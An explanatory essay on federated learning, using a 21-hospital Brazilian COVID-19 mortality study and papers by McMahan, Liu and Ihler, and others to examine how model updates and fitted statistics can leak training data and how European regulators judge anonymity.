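# Privacy from sending trained models instead of raw data, and what still leaks

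## How a model is learned from data held in many places

Federated learning trains one model on data held in many separate places. Each phone, hospital or company keeps its own records, runs part of the computation on them, and sends only the resulting numbers, such as a fitted model or a proposed change to a shared one, to a coordinating computer that combines them. Statisticians had already studied closely related methods under the name distributed estimation. Much of this work began as a way to reduce communication, with privacy as a second benefit. The amount of privacy depends on what the transmitted numbers reveal about the records, and so on which numbers are sent and who can see them.

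### One model for 21 hospitals

Between March and August 2020, 21 hospitals across Brazil collected data on 17,022 patients who had taken a COVID-19 test. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, set out to predict which hospitalized patients would die, using 22 routine measurements such as age, heart rate and blood counts. The smallest hospital had 86 patients, which gives a model very little to learn from, and hospitals often cannot pool their records to make up for this. Soltan, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *A scalable federated learning solution for secondary care using low-cost microcomputing*, cite ethical, legal and technical limits on data sharing between hospitals, and Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, adds cost.

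Wichmann and colleagues had each hospital train a model on its own patients' data and send the model to a central computer. Each hospital is called a client, meaning a party that holds its own data and takes part in training. The central computer is called the server, and it collects and combines what the clients send.

One of their models was a logistic regression, and it is simple enough to write down. For patient $i$ with measurements $x_{i1}, \dots, x_{i,22}$, the predicted probability of death is

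$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(w_0 + w_1 x_{i1} + \dots + w_{22}\, x_{i,22})\big)}$$

The 23 numbers $w_0, \dots, w_{22}$ are the parameters, and training means choosing them using a loss, which measures how bad a prediction was. Here the loss $f_i(w)$ is $-\log p_i$ if the patient died and $-\log(1-p_i)$ if the patient survived, so a confident wrong prediction gives a large loss. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Moving the parameters a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss, and most training consists of repeating this step.

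Now suppose hospital $k$ has $n_k$ patients and all $K$ hospitals together have $n$. Write $F_k(w)$ for the average loss over hospital $k$'s patients. The average loss over everybody is then

$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$$

The average over all patients is a weighted average of the hospital averages. The same holds for gradients, so a server can combine the gradients from 21 hospitals into the gradient for the pooled data without receiving any patient's record.

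### Fitting locally and combining once

The cheapest scheme has one round of communication. Each hospital finds the parameters that best fit its own patients and sends them off, and the server merges the 21 answers. With the loss above, the best fit is also the maximum likelihood estimate: the parameter values that give the highest probability to the outcomes that actually occurred. In symbols, hospital $k$ computes

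$$\hat{w}_k = \arg\min_w F_k(w)$$

and the server takes the plain average, known as linear averaging:

$$\bar{w} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{w}_k$$

When clients differ a lot in size, weights of $n_k/n$ are the natural replacement for $1/K$. For the logistic regression, each of the 21 hospitals sends 23 numbers, 483 in all, regardless of how many patients there are.

Liu and Ihler (2014), in *Distributed Estimation, Information Loss and Exponential Families*, studied this two-step procedure and named communication and privacy as its advantages. Their theorems concern accuracy, while the case for privacy is the observation that a site sends its parameters once and never sends its records.

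Averaging parameters can give different results for the same data, depending on which parameters the sites report. Liu and Ihler illustrate this with a bell curve centred on zero whose spread is unknown. Suppose two equally large sites estimate variances of 1 and 9. The average, 5, is exactly the variance that the pooled data would give. But if the sites report standard deviations instead, 1 and 3, the average is 2, which corresponds to a variance of 4. Liu and Ihler's alternative, KL averaging, avoids this problem by combining the fitted distributions instead of the raw parameters.

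How much accuracy does a single round give up? Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A review of distributed statistical inference*, report a bound that Zhang and colleagues proved in 2013. If $n$ records are split evenly at random, $m$ to a site, then under suitable regularity conditions the expected squared error of the average is at most

$$\frac{C_1}{n} + \frac{C_2}{m^2} + \text{smaller terms}$$

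where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The $C_1/n$ term shrinks at the same rate as the error of a fit to the pooled data. The $C_2/m^2$ term is the price of working separately. A fit to few records tends to be off in a consistent direction, and averaging many fits that are all off in the same direction does not cancel the error. The price is negligible only when $m$ is much larger than $\sqrt{n}$. For the Brazilian data $\sqrt{n}$ is about 130. An even split would give each hospital about 810 patients, which looks comfortable, but the real split was far from even and the smallest hospital falls below 130. The constants matter too, so this is a rough guide at best.

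The server can greatly reduce the error with one extra round of communication. It sends the average back to the sites, collects the first and second derivatives of each local loss at that point, and takes a single corrective step. Gao and colleagues report that this replaces the $1/m^2$ term with terms of order $1/m^4$ and $1/n^2$.

Neural networks are harder to average, because two networks can make nearly the same predictions with quite different parameters. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. When the two networks started from different random parameters, their average was a bad model. When they started from the same random parameters, the average did markedly better on the full training set than either network alone. This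 is a good reason to start each round of local training from a shared model, and to repeat the process.

### Sending a model back and forth

Hospitals were using iterative schemes for ordinary regression before anyone applied them to phones. One of the earliest, GLORE (Grid Binary Logistic Regression), finds the same coefficients as a pooled analysis would, according to the survey in *Federated analytics for non-communicable disease surveillance in the European health data space*. *Privacy-protecting, reliable response data discovery using COVID-19 patient observations* describes how a consortium ran it. In each iteration, every institution sends a hub one vector and one square matrix, built from the first and second derivatives of its local likelihood. The hub adds up the vectors and matrices, updates the coefficients and sends the new coefficients back. With 22 predictors, the vector would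 have 23 entries and the matrix 529.

For a neural network with a million parameters, that matrix would have a trillion entries, so federated learning relies on gradients alone. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues describe the typical round in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019). The server picks some of the available clients and sends them the current model. Each client computes an update from its own data and sends it back, and the server combines the updates to change the shared model.

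McMahan and colleagues gave two recipes for the update. In FedSGD, short for federated stochastic gradient descent, a client computes the gradient on its local data at the current model $w_t$, that is $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$, and sends it. The server takes one step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. If every client takes part, this is identical to gradient descent on the pooled data. The drawback is that training needs many rounds, because each round takes only one step.

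The second recipe, FedAvg (federated averaging), comes from rewriting the first. Instead of sending $g_k$, a client could take the step itself, arriving at $w^k = w_t - \eta g_k$, and the server could average the resulting models:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k$$

The result is the same, but a client that takes its own steps can take more than one before reporting back. In FedAvg, each client splits its data into batches of size $B$, takes a gradient step on each batch, and makes $E$ passes over its data before it reports to the server. A client with 600 images, batches of 10 and 5 passes takes 300 steps per round. It may send its new local model $w^k$ or the net change $w^k - w_t$. Both carry the same information because the server already has $w_t$. The word "update" here means a gradient, a net change or a local model.

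FedAvg needed far fewer rounds than FedSGD. McMahan and colleagues spread the digit images over 100 clients and counted the rounds until a network reached 99% accuracy. FedSGD needed 626 and FedAvg as few as 18. In a deliberately harder version, where most clients held only two of the ten digits, the gap narrowed to 483 rounds for FedSGD and 173 for FedAvg. A more realistic task was to predict the next word in 10 million social media posts, grouped by author into more than 500,000 clients. FedSGD took 820 rounds to reach an accuracy that FedAvg reached in 35. More local work did not always help, and training on one text task stalled or diverged when clients made very many passes over their data between averages. If each client trains to completion and there is only one round, FedAvg becomes the one-shot scheme.

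Wichmann and colleagues used FedAvg with all 21 hospitals in every round, and accuracy levelled off after about five rounds. They measured the benefit by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor. The hospitals with the least data have the most to gain from taking part. For a small neural network, the shared model beat the hospitals' own models by 0.06 on average, and by 0.35 at the hospital with 86 patients. For logistic regression, the average gain was a negligible 0.002. At most hospitals, the uncertainty range for the gain included zero, and at the two largest, the locally trained versions of both models did slightly better than the shared ones.

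### Why the schemes arose

The relative importance of the two motives, saving communication and keeping control of data, depends on where the data is held. On phones, saving communication matters most. McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 MB per second or less, and phones that would take part only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Computation on the phone was almost no constraint by comparison, so FedAvg does more of it to reduce the number of communication rounds. They also described the data on phones as "privacy sensitive, large in quantity, or both", and either property is a reason to leave it there.

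Organizations keep their data separate mainly for reasons of ownership and confidentiality. Avent and colleagues list companies that are barred from sharing data for legal or contractual reasons, and single companies that cannot move data between regions. Soltan and colleagues developed a COVID-19 screening test with four UK hospital groups, which kept custody of their records throughout. The NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the work, says the hardware cost £45 to £85 per hospital, the price of a Raspberry Pi. By September 2026, seven European hospitals were testing a shared cardiology platform on real clinical data, according to ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform*.

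The techniques used in federated learning are older than the term. Avent and colleagues trace cryptographic methods for computing on encrypted data to the early 1980s. Engineers had also trained speech recognition networks by repeatedly averaging models, but they did this inside data centres, with at most 16 machines on fast networks and data spread evenly among them. McMahan and colleagues coined the term in 2016 for training across huge numbers of unreliable phones, each holding a small and unrepresentative sample. By 2019 Avent and colleagues had widened the definition to include small groups of institutions, while still requiring that raw data stay with the client. Daly, Eichner and colleagues have since proposed, in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), replacing that requirement with control over how the data are used.

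### Who sees what

Whether an update gives anything away depends on who is looking at it. Four observers cover most of the cases that matter.

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. Daly and colleagues describe an attacker who cannot change the code running on the server but can store everything that arrives and analyse it later. In plain federated learning, this attacker sees the model the server sent out and every client's separate update, in every round. A phone in a large deployment will probably take part only once, while a hospital may send an update in every round. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, limits the server to seeing only the sum of the updates, and some definitions of "honest-but-curious" assume a similar limit. *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020), for instance, gives its honest-but-curious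 party access to the averaged gradient only, so a result about "honest-but-curious" attackers may concern one who sees each client's update or one who sees only the combined result. Wichmann and colleagues assume that the server and the hospitals are all honest, which rules out this kind of attacker.

Each update depends on the client's data and on the model the client received. A server that alters the model gets the same kinds of message as one that doesn't, but it can pick parameters that make the updates reveal more about the data. Unless something prevents it, the server can also send different parameters to different clients. A client that simply runs the training program it downloads has no obvious way to notice.

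Another client sees much less. It receives the shared model in the rounds it joins, and it knows its own update. The new shared model is a weighted average that includes that client's contribution, so a client that knows its weight can subtract its share and keep the combined contribution of the others. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) points out that late in training, when models barely change between rounds, even subtracting its share from the previous shared model gives a fairly good estimate. The remainder reveals little about any one participant when there are thousands, but when only two hospitals take part, it is the other hospital's update.

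The outsider sees only the final model, not the updates. That can still be a lot of access, since a company may install a finished keyboard model on hundreds of millions of phones. Avent and colleagues distinguish someone who can only feed the model inputs and read its predictions from someone who has fully broken into a device and can read the model's parameters. They also list the engineers who commission the training. These engineers may see intermediate models from several runs, which gives them more information than the outsider has, though usually less than the server receives.

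## The argument that sending models protects privacy

The case for federated learning as a privacy measure starts from the fact that none of these observers receives another party's records, only numbers computed from them. McMahan and colleagues made the case in a few sentences in 2016. Spelled out, it has four premises. First, the records never reach the server. Second, nobody can steal records from a server that never received them, and its operator cannot reuse them or hand them to a court. Third, an update is a summary made only to improve the current model. Fourth, a summary hides the individuals whose records went into it.

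The premises about what the server lacks hold up better than the ones about what an update hides.

### What the server never receives

The records stay where they are as long as each client runs the program it is meant to run, but training still uses them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, makes this point in *Federated Learning* (2025), a briefing it wrote with Spain's data protection agency. A hospital that trains a model on its own computers is still processing its patients' data and needs a legal basis for doing so.

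Sending models instead of data makes theft harder, because a thief can get everyone's records by breaking into one central database but would have to break into every client in a federation to get the same records. The EDPS considers it very unlikely that a single breach would expose all the training data. A thief who gets into the server can still take whatever updates it has kept, so McMahan and colleagues slightly overstate the protection when they write that only the device, rather than the device and the cloud, remains open to attack. They also wrote that updates "can (and should) be ephemeral", but deleting them is up to the operator, and Daly and colleagues, who work on Google's systems, concede that users and auditors have little means of checking what a server does. The devices are also vulnerable, since most phone owners lack the skills and resources that an organization can put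 into security.

Perhaps the strongest part of the argument is that sending models limits how data can be reused. A company that stores people's messages can later train any model on them or use them for another purpose, while one that stores only gradients for a keyboard model has far fewer options. A court order can also make the company hand over the updates it has kept, but not messages it never had. The original records are still on the phone or at the hospital, where a court order can reach them.

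McMahan and colleagues also compared their method with the common alternative of stripping names from a dataset and storing the rest centrally. Someone who joins such a dataset with other data may be able to identify the people in it. Sending updates at least avoids storing a row for each person in one place.

### What a summary can give away

McMahan and colleagues described sending updates as a direct application of data minimization, the principle of collecting only what a task needs, which they credited to a 2012 White House report on consumer privacy. Although an update serves a single task, its numbers can carry information unrelated to that task, as they showed in a footnote.

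Their example is a model that treats a text as a bag of words, meaning that it looks only at which words occur and how often. Suppose a phone uses a logistic regression of this kind to predict which of the user's messages will get a reply. The model has one parameter for each word in its vocabulary, and $x_{ij}$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs in message $i$. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the message got a reply and 0 if it did not, and let $p_i$ be the predicted probability. The gradient's entry for word $j$ is then

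$$\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i} (p_i - y_i)\,x_{ij}$$

If the user never typed word $j$, every count is zero and so is the entry. If the user did type it, the entry is almost certainly nonzero, because the terms would have to cancel exactly to give zero. The server can therefore tell which words the user has typed by checking which entries are nonzero. McMahan and colleagues expected it to be harder to extract information from the sum of many gradients from a dense neural network, where most parameters respond to most inputs, but they added that attacks were still possible.

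The gradient in this example is a sum over all the user's messages, but the summing does not keep them private. Sums can expose individuals in other ways. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gives an example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A company publishes the total annual pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report gives the total for its five-person product engineering team, €480,000, and shows that the company employs six engineers. Anyone with both documents can subtract to find that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

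Each total alone hides its members reasonably well, but subtracting one from the other leaves one person's data. A hospital that sends a new model every time its patient list changes may create the same problem, because the server can compare the models. How well a summary hides people depends on how many people it covers and what else the observer knows. The EDPB accepts that many techniques for identifying people work less well on averages than on individual records, but adds that this depends on how much data goes into the average.

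### What the data-processing inequality proves

McMahan and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for trusting updates. They wrote that, by the data-processing inequality, updates can never contain more information than the raw data, "and will generally contain much less". The inequality proves the first claim, but the second is an expectation.

The theorem goes as follows. Let $D$ be everything in the client's dataset, $w$ the model the client received, and $R$ the random numbers that the training program uses, for instance to shuffle records into batches. The random numbers have nothing to do with the data. The update is some function of the three:

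$$U = g(D, w, R)$$

Now let $S$ be anything an observer might want to know, such as whether a particular patient has diabetes. Mutual information, written $I$, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. For any given $w$,

$$I(S; U) \le I(S; D)$$

The proof is simple. Someone who has $D$ can draw fresh random numbers, run the training program and obtain an update with exactly the same distribution as the real one. They can therefore guess anything at least as well as an observer who sees only the update. The argument also holds over many rounds of training. It even covers a dishonest server that sends out a specially altered model, because a server that had $D$ could run the altered model on it directly.

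The argument holds only if $D$ includes everything the message depends on, and a real message also has a sender's address and a time of arrival. McMahan and colleagues mention that the times when phones are available may be related to the data on them, since speakers of American and British English probably charge their phones at different hours. They propose hiding the sender. The server does not need to identify the source of an update, so clients can send it through an anonymizing network such as Tor or through a trusted third party.

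The inequality therefore establishes the weak claim that an update reveals no more than the data, but not the strong claim that an update reveals little about any individual. It allows an update to reveal everything in the data, so a client that sent a complete copy of its records as its "update" would still satisfy it, with both sides equal.

The expectation that updates contain "much less" is often correct in terms of volume. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) repeats the argument nearly word for word, warns that updates "may still contain private information", and considers a phone that holds a large collection of video files. An update to a network with a million parameters takes up 4 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, which is tiny next to a video collection but enough to hold many small pictures. The fact that somebody most wants to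 hide, such as the result of a medical test, may take a single bit, so an update can leave out 99.9% of the data and still contain that fact.

According to *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024), sending updates preserves privacy only if nobody can reverse engineer them to learn about the training data, a condition the argument leaves out. The paper surveys attacks and concludes that this condition fails in a wide variety of settings. This is an empirical finding about particular models and updates, since no general inequality could have shown whether the condition holds.

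### Compared with what?

Even the weak claim compares only what a receiver learns from an update with what the same receiver would have learned from the data. It does not cover anyone who would never have received the data.

Other clients are in that position. If the 21 Brazilian hospitals had sent their records to a trusted data centre, no hospital would have seen anything derived from another's patients until the centre released a model. In federated learning, every hospital gets a new shared model in every round, and a curious one can search the successive models for traces of the others' patients. The EDPS also describes a fully decentralized version with no server. Clients send their local models directly to one another, so every receiver is a party that central training would have kept out. Whether this is better or worse for patients than one well-guarded data centre depends on how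 far they can trust the centre and the other hospitals, which the data-processing inequality does not address.

The argument also usually compares sending updates with uploading the records, which assumes that the company would otherwise collect them. That comparison is bound to favor federated learning, but McMahan and colleagues start from the observation that the sensitivity or size of the data on phones "may preclude logging to the data center". If the company would never have collected users' messages, it would have learned nothing from them without federated learning, so anything an update reveals is a new disclosure.

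Federated learning can therefore improve privacy in one place and reduce it in another. A research network that already pools its records in one registry gives the registry's operator less information when it switches to federated learning, but a keyboard maker that has never seen its users' messages starts to gain information about them. The keyboard maker's change may well be worth making, because people want keyboards that predict the right word, but the argument for it is then that this benefit outweighs a small loss of privacy, not that there is no loss.

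Hospitals could also each train a model on their own patients and share nothing. In the Brazilian study, this would have made the smallest hospital's model considerably less accurate but would not have reduced accuracy for the two largest. By taking part, those two sent out numbers derived from their patients' records with no measurable gain in accuracy on their own patients, though their data may have helped smaller hospitals.

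### How big an update is

The idea that a summary hides individuals is appealing largely because a summary is normally far smaller than the data it summarizes, so it seems to have no room for anyone's details.

The argument is correct for a simple regression. If a hospital fits a model with ten coefficients to data from 1,000 patients, each with nine measurements and one outcome, it holds 10,000 numbers and sends only 10. Many different sets of patient data would produce the same coefficients, so nobody can reconstruct the full table from the coefficients alone.

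The proportions reverse with neural networks. The table compares this regression with four networks that McMahan and colleagues trained, using the amount of data they gave to a single client.

| Model | One client's data | Numbers in one update | Numbers sent per item held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with ten coefficients | 10,000 table entries | 10 | 0.001 |
| Photo classifier | 864,000 pixel values (500 cropped colour photos) | about 1,000,000 | about 1.2 |
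| Digit classifier | 470,400 pixel values (600 images) | 1,663,370 | 3.5 |
| Next-character predictor, trained on Shakespeare | about 3,100 characters on average | 866,578 | about 280 |
| Next-word predictor, trained on social media posts | at most 5,000 words | 4,950,544 | at least 990 |

The last row is the most striking because the update is more than 2,000 times as large as the text it supposedly summarizes. The next-word model had a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so each word takes 14 bits to store, and 5,000 words take less than 9 kilobytes. The update takes about 20 megabytes at four bytes per parameter.

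The 20-megabyte update can hold at most 9 kilobytes of information about the user's text, because the data-processing inequality limits it to what the user typed. Most of the update must be redundant or reflect the model that the server sent out. Still, everything the user wrote would fit in the update many times over, so lack of space does not protect the user. A small update is not necessarily safe either, since ten coefficients at four bytes each come to 320 bits, which is more than enough to record one person's diagnosis.

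The ratio of data to parameters also depends on whether one counts all clients' data or a single client's. The Shakespeare experiment had 1,146 clients, one for each speaking part, with about 3.6 million characters of training text between them. That is roughly four characters for every parameter, so the finished model looks like a fairly compact summary of the plays. But each client's update had about 280 parameters for every character in an average part, so figures about the finished model can make the updates seem much safer than they are.

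### Minimization, confidentiality and anonymization

Much of the confusion about federated learning comes from using "privacy" to mean several different goals. Data minimization limits what each party receives and keeps. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) divides it into collecting only what a specific computation needs, combining people's data as early as possible, restricting access at every stage, and deleting data soon after use. Confidentiality means that only the intended parties can read something. Anonymization means that whatever is released reveals nothing specific to one individual, whoever reads it. According to Daly and colleagues, a released model should therefore not vary significantly depending on whether any particular user's data went into it.

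A hospital that encrypts its entire patient database, uploads it to a cloud service, and keeps the only key has kept the data confidential. It has not minimized the data, since the cloud service stores every record, and it has not anonymized the data. The EDPB stresses that encryption differs from anonymization because it is reversible by design. If a statistics office collects a long questionnaire from every household but publishes only carefully protected national totals, those totals may be anonymous even though the office collected and kept a great deal of data.

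Sending a bag-of-words gradient minimizes the data without anonymizing it. The phone sends one vector for one purpose over an encrypted connection, and the server can delete it a second later, which satisfies every test of minimization. But the vector still reveals which words the user typed.

According to Daly and colleagues, this combination was normal in the early years, from 2017 to 2020, when data stayed on devices and servers combined updates immediately, but there was "no formal anonymization". Some later systems added protections for the updates, for the finished model or for both. The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) distinguishes these protections in *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), part of a series with the US standards agency NIST. Input privacy prevents an adversary from learning anything from the updates during training, while output privacy prevents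 an adversary from learning about the training data from the finished model. A system with perfect input privacy can still produce a model that has memorized somebody's message, because hiding the updates does not change what the model learns from them.

### When European regulators accept that a model is anonymous

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous data, so the owner of a truly anonymous model has no GDPR obligations for the model itself. In September 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous once training is over.

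The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even when the developer never meant the model to reproduce it, so regulators must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood both that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model and that someone could obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so a model that anyone can download faces a harder test than one that only a company's employees can access.

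The developer must show that the model is anonymous. The EDPB lists evidence that regulators may look for, including differential privacy, the ratio of training data to parameters, and tests against known attacks. It cautions that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. A developer whose documents do not show anonymity may be in breach of the GDPR for that reason alone.

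That opinion deals with finished models, and the EDPS briefing published in June 2025 applies the same reasoning to updates. It says that nobody should assume the data clients exchange are anonymous, and that the assessment has to cover every local model as well as the final one. A local model is more likely to reveal its training data because it has just trained on one client's records. The briefing also says that reconstruction will work for only a fraction of the training data and in most cases may not be possible at all, and that federated learning carries lower risks than exchanging full datasets. The briefing is a technical description and does not set out EDPS policy.

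The 2026 draft guidelines go into more detail on how anonymity depends on who has the information. The same information can be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another, depending on what each could realistically find out. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the guidelines update a 2014 opinion and were open for public comment until 30 October 2026. They take account of the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, which IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) dates to 4 September 2025.

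In federated learning, a hospital's update might be personal data for the hospital but anonymous for an independent server operator that has no realistic way of linking it to a patient. But if the operator processes the updates on the hospital's behalf, the EDPB judges the data from the hospital's perspective for both of them, so the operator cannot treat the updates as anonymous just because it cannot identify the patients itself.

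The draft also gives a test for whether a conclusion about a person comes from that person's data. The test compares two versions of the released information, one produced from the full dataset and one produced with everything about John Smith removed. Differential privacy quantifies this comparison. If an observer can draw the same conclusion about Smith from both versions, it comes from facts about the population and not from Smith's record. The EDPB gives the example of a bank that learns from past loans which kinds of borrower tend to default, and then infers that a new applicant is a high risk. The applicant was never in the data, so the inference does not make the old data personal. In the same way, a model that predicts a high risk of death for an 80-year-old with low blood oxygen has not leaked that patient's record if it would have made the same prediction if it had been trained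 without that record.

For data to count as anonymous, the risk must be insignificant for each individual, though it need not be zero. Data fail this test if an attack exposes even one person in a large dataset, provided the attacker can tell which of its guesses is right. The EDPB expects AI agents to make such attacks quicker and cheaper, and it advises organizations to reassess periodically whether data they judged anonymous still are.

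## What a fitted statistical model reveals about its data

The simplest model anyone can fit to a set of numbers is their average. Suppose a company with 20 employees announces that their salaries average 50,000. One person joins, and the company announces a new average of 51,000. The newcomer earns

$$21 \times 51{,}000 - 20 \times 50{,}000 = 71{,}000$$

Each average covers at least 20 people, but subtraction reveals one person's salary, as it did with the EDPB's payroll totals. This can happen whenever someone releases an exact summary, changes the data by one record and releases the summary again. If the company had rounded both averages to the nearest thousand, subtraction would show only that the newcomer earns between 50,500 and 91,500.

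Subtraction reveals even more in a linear regression, where a hospital can send tables of totals instead of coefficients. Let $X$ be a table with one row per patient and one column per measurement, plus a column of ones for the intercept, and let $y$ be the list of outcomes. The hospital sends $X^\top X$, which holds the sum of the products of every pair of columns, and $X^\top y$, which holds the sum of each column multiplied by the outcomes. A central computer adds up the tables from all the sites and solves for the coefficients, which are identical to those from the pooled data. *Privacy-Preserving and Lossless Distributed Estimation of High-Dimensional Generalized Additive Mixed Models* (Schalk, Bischl and Rügamer, 2022) builds its method on these tables.

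Suppose one patient with measurements $x$ and outcome $y_0$ joins the hospital's dataset, and the hospital sends its totals again. The receiver can subtract the old totals from the new ones, which gives $xx^\top$ for the first table and $x y_0$ for the second. Because of the column of ones, one row of $xx^\top$ lists the patient's measurements and one entry of $x y_0$ is the outcome, so the receiver gets the whole record.

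A hospital that sends only its coefficients reveals less, because how much a new patient shifts them depends on all the other patients too. But researchers usually want standard errors as well. Suppose the hospital also sends the residual variance $\hat\sigma^2$ and the covariance matrix $V$ of its coefficients $\hat\beta$, which is standard output in statistical software. The receiver can then compute $X^\top X = \hat\sigma^2 V^{-1}$ and multiply it by $\hat\beta$ to get $X^\top y$, which recovers the tables of totals.

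### When the model is the totals in another form

Statisticians call totals like these sufficient statistics. A statistic is sufficient for a parameter if the rest of the data add no information about that parameter once the statistic is known. If a coin lands heads 530 times in 1,000 independent tosses, the number 530 is sufficient for estimating the coin's bias, and the order of the heads and tails adds nothing.

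In some families of distributions, a short list of totals is sufficient no matter how many records there are. Liu and Ihler work with full exponential families, whose densities have the form

$$p(x \mid \theta) = \exp\big(\theta^\top \phi(x) - \log Z(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is a fixed list of functions of a record, $\theta$ is a list of parameters of the same length, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. "Full" means that $\theta$ can take every value for which such a $Z(\theta)$ exists. The bell curve belongs to this class with $\phi(x) = (x, x^2)$, so its sufficient statistics are the sum of the values and the sum of their squares.

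For $m$ records, the log-likelihood is $\theta^\top \sum_i \phi(x_i) - m \log Z(\theta)$, which depends on the records only through the totals $\sum_i \phi(x_i)$. The best fit is the $\theta$ under which the expected value of $\phi$ equals its average in the data. If the list $\phi$ contains nothing redundant, each fitted model corresponds to exactly one set of averages. Anyone who has the model and knows $m$ can therefore compute the totals, so a site hides nothing by sending the model instead of the totals.

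A site may not realize that it is sending its totals. *Differentially Private and Federated Structure Learning in Bayesian Networks* (2025) describes a case in an earlier algorithm that learns which variables influence which others. Each site $p$ sends a matrix of parameters, which it calculates as

$$B_p = (\Sigma_p + \rho I)^{-1}(\rho W - \beta_p + \Sigma_p)$$

where $\Sigma_p = X^\top X / n_p$ is the site's table of products averaged over its patients. The server knows everything else in the formula: the shared model $W$, the correction term $\beta_p$ and the constant $\rho$. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in $\Sigma_p$ gives

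$$\Sigma_p = \big(\rho (W - B_p) - \beta_p\big)(B_p - I)^{-1}$$

whenever that inverse exists. The site seems to have sent a model, but the server can turn it back into the site's exact totals.

In logistic regression, which the Brazilian hospitals used, each patient's measurements enter the likelihood through a separate curved term, so no short list of totals can replace the records when the measurements are continuous. GLORE therefore needs several rounds of communication with the hospitals, while linear regression needs only one. For the same reason, a hospital's fitted logistic coefficients do not reveal its totals.

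### What combining local fits costs

KL averaging, Liu and Ihler's method for merging local models, works through these averages. It chooses the parameters that minimize

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x \mid \hat\theta_k) \,\|\, p(x \mid \theta)\big)$$

for $d$ sites of equal size with local fits $\hat\theta_1, \dots, \hat\theta_d$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution stands in for another: it is the average, over records drawn from the first, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. In a full exponential family, the minimum is exactly the estimate that the pooled data would have given. The reason is simple. Each local model is equivalent to its site's average of $\phi$, the average of those averages is the average over all the data, and that corresponds to the pooled fit.

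In the earlier example, two equally large sites estimate variances of 1 and 9. KL averaging gives the pooled variance, 5, whether the sites report variances, standard deviations or precisions (one divided by the variance). Simply averaging the precisions would give a variance of only 1.8.

Outside full exponential families, a local fit can omit information the server needs. Suppose each record is a pair of measurements with independent errors of variance 1, and the true means are known to lie on a circle of known radius around zero, so only the angle is unknown. A site estimates the angle by averaging its records and taking the direction of the resulting point. The point's distance from the centre indicates how reliable that estimate is, because a small error changes the angle much more when the point is close to the centre. If a site sends only the angle, without the distance, the server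 can't weight the sites properly.

The statistician Bradley Efron quantified this kind of loss in 1975 using statistical curvature, $\gamma$, a measure of how far a family of distributions departs from the exponential form. Fisher information measures how precisely data determine a parameter, and each independent record contributes the same amount. Reducing $n$ records to their maximum likelihood estimate loses about $\gamma^2$ records' worth of this information. If the data are split across $d$ sites and each site fits its own model, the total loss is about $d\gamma^2$ records' worth, which is $(d-1)\gamma^2$ more than with a single fit to the pooled data.

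Liu and Ihler prove that no way of combining the local estimates can avoid this. In large samples, the expected squared distance between the combined estimate and the pooled one is at least

$$\frac{(d-1)\,\gamma^2}{n^2 I}$$

where $I$ is the Fisher information in one record. KL averaging reaches this bound, and plain averaging of parameters generally does not.

The loss is usually small. For means on a circle of radius $r$, the curvature is $1/r$, so with a radius of 1 and ten sites, splitting the data loses nine records' worth of information. If the sites have 1,000 records between them, that adds about 0.9% to the squared error of the pooled estimate. The approximation needs reasonably large samples. Liu and Ihler simulated a similar problem, with an ellipse and ten sites, and their results matched the theory closely once the sites had about 250 records in total. With fewer records, plain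 averaging was much worse than KL averaging.

### Information about a parameter and about a person

These results concern how much the local models retain about the parameter. They don't establish whether the models protect privacy, since a lossless summary doesn't necessarily expose people and a lossy one may still do so.

Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 patients for an infection and reports that 130 were positive. If the cases are independent and equally likely, the count is a sufficient statistic for the infection rate, meaning it keeps all the information the individual results contain about that rate. But it reveals very little about any one patient. Given the count, every way of assigning the 130 positive results to the 1,000 patients is equally likely, so an observer who knows nothing else can only give each patient a 13% chance of being positive. If the count were 0 or 1,000, however,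 it would reveal every patient's result.

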